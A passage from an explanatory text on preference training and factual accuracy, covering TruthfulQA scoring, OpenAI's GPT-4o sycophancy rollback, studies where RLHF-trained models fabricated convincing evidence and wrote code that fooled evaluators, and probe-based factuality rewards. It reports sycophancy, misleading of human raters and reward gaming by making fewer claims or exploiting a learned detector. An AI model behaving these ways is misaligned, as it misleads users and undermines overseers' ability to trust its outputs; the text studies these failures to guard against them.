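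TruthfulQA scores are not comparable between studies, because each study ran the test differently. Li and colleagues gave the model four or five options and asked it to repeat the correct one. Ferrao and colleagues measured the share of probability the model gave to the true options, and *RLHS* used a newer version with only two options per question. The direction of the change can still be compared, and it varied with the data, the model and the stage of training.

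### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

All three versions supply the answers, and the model only has to prefer a true one to a false one. A model that writes its own answer also decides which claims to make, how many, and how confidently. Training can change these choices without changing how the model ranks a fixed set of options. For example, the shopping chatbots' multiple-choice answers deteriorated much less than what they told customers. In a more extreme case, the 9B adapter's TruthfulQA score rose from 61.0% to 62.1% while its win rate in open-ended chat fell to 0.2%.

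A model that gives longer answers with more claims will also mislead people more often, even if each claim is as likely to be correct as before. If each claim is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with four claims has a 19% chance of containing an error, and one with ten claims has a 40% chance.

In an example from Singhal and colleagues, their model was asked which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO it answered "paper cups and plastic cups". After PPO it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but explained that the magnetic force between the two metals would make them separate. In fact, the magnet attracts the iron and leaves the aluminium behind. A multiple-choice test would record the improved answer but not the false explanation.

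Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to truthfulness. The smallest model in *More RLHF, More Trust?* failed to repeat any of the options 8% of the time even before training, so a change in how well a model follows the format would affect its score. A sample answer in the appendix pairs the number of one option with the wording of another.

Li and colleagues chose the multiple-choice task because judging free text takes extra labour. Judging free text also isn't always reliable, as the low agreement among raters in *Machine Bullshit* shows. Checking the text against a list of facts the model was given, as in the shopping scenarios, avoids much of this difficulty, but few real conversations come with such a list.

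### The GPT-4o rollback

The studies so far trained models with at most 9 billion parameters, but there is one well-documented case from a widely used system. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

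The post describes training with several reward signals at once, whose relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

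The covariance formula shows how this could happen. If the reward is a weighted sum of two signals, r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, then

Cov(g, r) = w₁ · Cov(g, r₁) + w₂ · Cov(g, r₂).

Let g be 1 for agreeable answers and 0 for others, and suppose its covariance is −0.02 with the primary signal and +0.04 with user feedback (both numbers are invented). With weights of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user feedback, the weighted total is −0.008, so weak training makes the model less agreeable. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total is +0.004, so weak training makes it more agreeable. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the direction of the change while β and both signals stay the same.

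OpenAI went ahead with the release because offline evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would probably do well in it.

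The account is limited evidence about training signals. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and published no experiment that removes one change at a time, so its view of what the thumbs data contributed rests on the judgement of people who had seen the internal results. The behaviour also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and changing that prompt reduced much of the harm before the full rollback. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to both training and system prompts.

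The account doesn't mention a KL penalty, so we can't learn anything from it about KL regularisation. We don't know whether the update used a penalty, how strong it was, or which model served as the reference. We couldn't infer this from the outcome either, because raising the share of agreeable answers from 30% to 50%, which users would surely notice, can take a KL divergence of as little as 0.09 nats per response.

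## Making comparisons test factual accuracy

Thumbs-up ratings and shoppers' first impressions record how readers reacted to an answer, which is a poor guide to its truth. A comparison tests factual accuracy only if it meets three conditions: the two responses differ in accuracy, the rater can tell which one is accurate, and the label separates accuracy from presentation. Three pairs of answers to "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" show how each condition can fail.

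The responses "It opened in 1889" and "Great question! The tower opened in 1889" give the same date, so neither the rater's choice between them nor a relabelling of the pair can show whether that date is correct.

"The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" and "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887" differ only in the date. Work on the tower began in 1887, so both years look plausible to someone who half remembers its history. Raters who don't look up the date have to guess, and over many raters the two answers will win about equally often.

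A comparison is a poor test of factual accuracy when the two responses also differ in confidence. For example, a rater might compare two answers about when the Eiffel Tower opened, "I think it was 1889, but I'm not certain" and "The tower opened in 1887, to great acclaim". Even a rater who knows that 1889 is correct may prefer the confident answer. If the rater picks the hesitant one, the label doesn't show whether they chose it for its date or its modesty.

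### How many errors raters have to notice

Raters don't need to catch every error. Suppose a rater notices an error with probability d and then picks the accurate answer, and otherwise picks at random. The accurate answer wins with probability

d + (1 − d)/2 = (1 + d)/2.

In the accuracy-and-polish example, accuracy held steady if raters chose the accurate answer 58% of the time, which would require them to notice only about 15% of errors.

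Raters need to notice more errors if they judge by tone whenever they miss one. Suppose they notice a fraction d of errors and otherwise pick the more assertive answer 70% of the time. When the inaccurate answer is the more assertive one, the accurate answer wins with probability d + 0.3(1 − d), which is about 40% for d = 0.15. Raters would have to notice 29% of errors to make the two answers equally likely to win.

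When the accurate answer is the assertive one, it wins about 75% of the time. If the accurate answer is the assertive one in half the pairs and the inaccurate answer is in the other half, a reward model that represents accuracy and assertiveness separately can learn a weight for each, 0.34 for accuracy and 0.73 for assertiveness. If the inaccurate answer is always the assertive one, the reward model learns to score assertive, inaccurate answers above hesitant, accurate ones.

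### Assertive wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how tone affects the errors people notice. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They told the models to write cautiously or authoritatively, or gave no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and could check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table excludes refusals.

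| Hidden instruction | Answers with errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did in ordinary answers, less than a tenth as many in authoritative answers, and more than half as many in cautious ones. They reported the fewest errors in authoritative answers and the most in cautious ones, the reverse of what the researchers found.

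The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each instruction, so their error rates come from roughly 6, 12 and 14 errors. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers on ordinary and authoritative answers is much too large to be chance.

In another part of the study, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 answers and a separate group rated the same answers for overall quality. Refusals lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Some of that difference may come from the marking, since people who miss most errors can't reliably measure how much errors matter. But the difference also suggests that a single quality rating contains little information about accuracy.

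Raters who judge accuracy by how assertive a response sounds learn little about what the model is sure of. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) used political statements that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. They compared a model's internal certainty about whether a statement was true with how assertively it explained its verdict. The two were only weakly related, and explanations were often highly assertive when certainty was low.

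### Raters who approve wrong answers

These studies compared ways of writing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training itself makes errors harder to notice. They used PPO to train models either to answer two-option questions about stories of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for their answers, or to write programs to solve algorithmic problems. People judged the models' output before and after training.

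For the reading task, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the story and had three minutes to decide which option was right. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned a bonus for correct judgements. The table shows how often they approved a wrong output on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

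| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, while overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on its programs. Its arguments more often contained convincing invented evidence, and its programs were harder to read and better at passing the few tests that evaluators wrote.

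Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for correctness alone. Its outputs were correct more often, and evaluators approved far fewer wrong ones than after the other runs. On the reading task, evaluators often said they were unsure, because the training had not rewarded the model for persuasive arguments.

A later replication casts doubt on how typical the reading results are. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the original code gave the reward models only the question, the two options and the argument. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. The language model was given only the beginning of each story, which, according to GPT-4o, was too little to settle the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases.

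Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run based on Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer Llama model and giving both that model and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the same text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Access to the full stories therefore accounts for most of the gain.

Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic in human evaluation. That is true of some rating work, and the shopping chatbots that Liang and colleagues studied also learned from buyers who couldn't check anything. But developers who give raters or reward models the relevant documents should expect smaller increases than those in the table. The replication did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.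 People might also approve more of the repaired model's wrong answers, though it would give fewer of them.

### Scoring claims instead of whole answers

A developer can also check an answer's claims one by one instead of asking people for an overall verdict. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) used this approach to build comparisons for DPO without human labels. Its method samples several answers to a prompt, estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and marks the answer with the higher average as preferred. The estimates come either from comparing the claims with reference texts or from the model's own confidence in them.

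A comparison that checks answers against reference texts can meet all three conditions if the texts cover the claims. Ranking answers by the model's confidence takes fewer resources but can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. If a model wrongly gives 1887 as the opening year nine times out of ten, this method will rank answers with that date higher.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning and preference training often led models to make more false statements. One cause was training on facts or texts unfamiliar to the model, plausibly because a model trained to imitate an expert's answer learns to state details confidently whether or not it knows them. Lin and colleagues changed both stages to take factual accuracy into account, using DPO for the second. The resulting models made fewer false claims and still followed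 instructions well.

### Rewards from a model's internal activations

Checking every claim with a web search becomes expensive when training produces millions of claims. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) therefore checked a large sample once and trained probes on the internal activations of a language model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, to reproduce the verdicts. The prompts asked for long, detailed answers on subjects such as law, medicine and biography.

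Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro split the answers into about five million claims and checked them online. It found support for 65%, marked 23% as unsupported and left 12% undecided. The average answer contained about 42 supported and 15 unsupported claims.

Training works on one claim at a time:

1. Gemma writes a long answer.
2. One probe finds the claims in it, and another estimates the probability that each is false.
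3. If the estimate is at least 0.7, a new prompt asks the model to maintain, correct or retract the claim, and the model writes 32 replies.
4. Two more probes score the corrections and retractions.
5. An on-policy update raises the probability of replies that score above the average for their claim.

This arrangement was designed to meet the three conditions. The 32 replies differ in whether they deal with the error. Gemini could identify which ones did by searching the web, and the scoring probes were trained on its verdicts on about 660,000 replies. A language model separately checks that each reply is readable and specific, so the probes don't need to measure presentation. Scoring the replies during the first 300 updates cost about $3,800 in computing time, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini throughout.

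The main result is a 58% reduction in unsupported claims, but most of it depends on keeping the probes running after training. Inserting the model's corrections into an answer as it wrote made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounts for 35 percentage points. The errors those corrections dealt with directly account for another 13, and the remaining 10 come from the trained model making fewer unsupported claims by itself. Gemma without this training, but with the same probes and inserted corrections, reduced unsupported claims by about 31%.

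The 10% reduction is the result relevant to preference training. Unsupported claims fell from 17.5 to 15.8 per answer, while the total number of claims barely changed, from 63.6 to 63.4. When Gemini compared whole answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity, it rated the trained model's answer better in 50.9% of pairs. Accuracy therefore improved with little visible change in style, whereas training in the sparse-feature study had relied heavily on style.

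Supervised fine-tuning on the replies used to train the probes didn't reduce unsupported claims in the model's ordinary answers. This was a single run, so it is weak evidence that the on-policy reward made the difference.

### Where the divergence goes

Prasad and colleagues also measured how far the trained model had moved from the original Gemma on supported and unsupported claims. They trained it using a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02 and reset the reference model every 192 updates, but the measurements compare the final model with the original one.

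| Answers used | Direction | Supported claims, nats per token | Unsupported claims, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's | Forward KL | 0.0127 | 0.0166 |
| Trained model's | Reverse KL | 0.0151 | 0.0187 |

The divergence is 31% higher on unsupported claims in the original model's answers and 24% higher in the trained model's. The paper's text gives the difference as 10 to 20%, which doesn't match its table. The researchers take this as evidence that training mainly changed the model where it had been wrong, but they warn that the results varied a lot between runs.

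However, if the trained model's answers also contain about 42 supported and 15 unsupported claims, and the claims are equally long, about 70% of the total divergence on these claims falls on the supported ones. This is because there are far more of them, even though they were already true and the reward was aimed at errors.

Much of the divergence was probably unrelated to accuracy. Lowering the share of unsupported claims from 27.6% to 24.9% requires only about 0.12 nats per answer, if errors occur independently. The measured divergence on the claims would be 0.9 nats even if each claim were a single token, and most are longer. Some of the remaining divergence may come from harmless changes of wording.

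Training applied both the reward and the penalty only to the short replies about flagged claims, so the changes in ordinary answers are a side effect. A penalty on the long answers might have left more of the supported claims unchanged. Prasad and colleagues didn't train the same model on general preferences, so we can't tell from their figures whether improving accuracy takes more or less divergence than improving style.

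### Scoring better by claiming less

An average over claims can rise without the model getting any more facts right. An answer with nine correct claims out of ten scores 90%, and an answer that makes only one claim, a correct one, scores 100%. A model trained on that comparison learns to leave out nine claims, eight of them true. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the instruction to write cautiously had a similar effect. The researchers found fewer errors, partly because the answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The refusal rate also rose from 3.5% to 24%.

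Counting claims, as Prasad and colleagues did, is a simple check. The number of claims per answer barely dropped for the trained model by itself, but it fell from 63.6 to 59.1 with inserted corrections. To prevent the model from retracting claims too easily, they also gave vague retractions no reward during training and set the maximum reward at 0.65 for a retraction, compared with 0.95 for a correction.

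However, standing by a claim earned no reward either, even if the claim was true. The detector sometimes flagged true claims, about 1.2 per answer. The original model stood by 37% of those, and the trained model by almost none. The damage was limited because around 88% of the flagged claims were unsupported. With a less precise detector, the same training would teach a model to abandon many true statements when they were flagged.

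In about 3% of answers with inserted corrections, a mistaken retraction near the beginning derailed the rest. In one, the model correctly fixed a detail about a real Supreme Court case, then said it had never heard of the case, and kept alternating between discussing it and retracting what it had written.

### Gaming the detector

A probe used as a reward is a learned reward model, so a policy can exploit its errors. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could raise its score only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations. They found no sign that it had learned to fool the probes, but say that more optimisation could change this.

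An earlier version of the experiment used Gemma's own written verdicts as the reward instead of probes, and the trained model made more unsupported claims than before. The researchers attribute this to Gemma being poor at telling good replies from bad ones. They considered the run too expensive to repeat with the final method, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Gemini provided the verdicts used to train the probes and also graded the final results. If it consistently accepts a certain false claim, training can reward that claim and the evaluation will count it as correct. The researchers checked more than 500 of Gemini's verdicts by hand, which makes widespread errors less likely but can't rule out rare ones that training might amplify.

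### Facts the reference policy almost never gives

Even a perfect detector can't supply a missing fact. If the reference policy gives the right answer once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 32 replies has a 0.3% chance of containing it. Raising its probability to 50% would take 3.9 nats of KL divergence, which is within many budgets, but on-policy training can't reinforce an answer it never samples.

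A developer could write the correct answer into a comparison by hand, which might teach the model one obscure date but wouldn't help with the next. Lin and colleagues also found that training a model on unfamiliar facts can encourage false statements. Admitting uncertainty transfers more easily because the same behaviour suits thousands of questions.

The results for Gemma fit this. Before training, most of its attempted corrections missed the actual error, and only 15% succeeded. Training raised the share of detected errors it corrected from 4% to 17% and the share it properly retracted from 13% to 36%, but nearly half of the detected errors remained.

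In one typical retraction, the model had written that the European Commission blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005. It withdrew the claim and advised the reader to check the source, but didn't give the correct year, 2019. The retraction is useful, but a reader who needs the correct year still has to find it elsewhere, as would a developer who wanted the model to know it.
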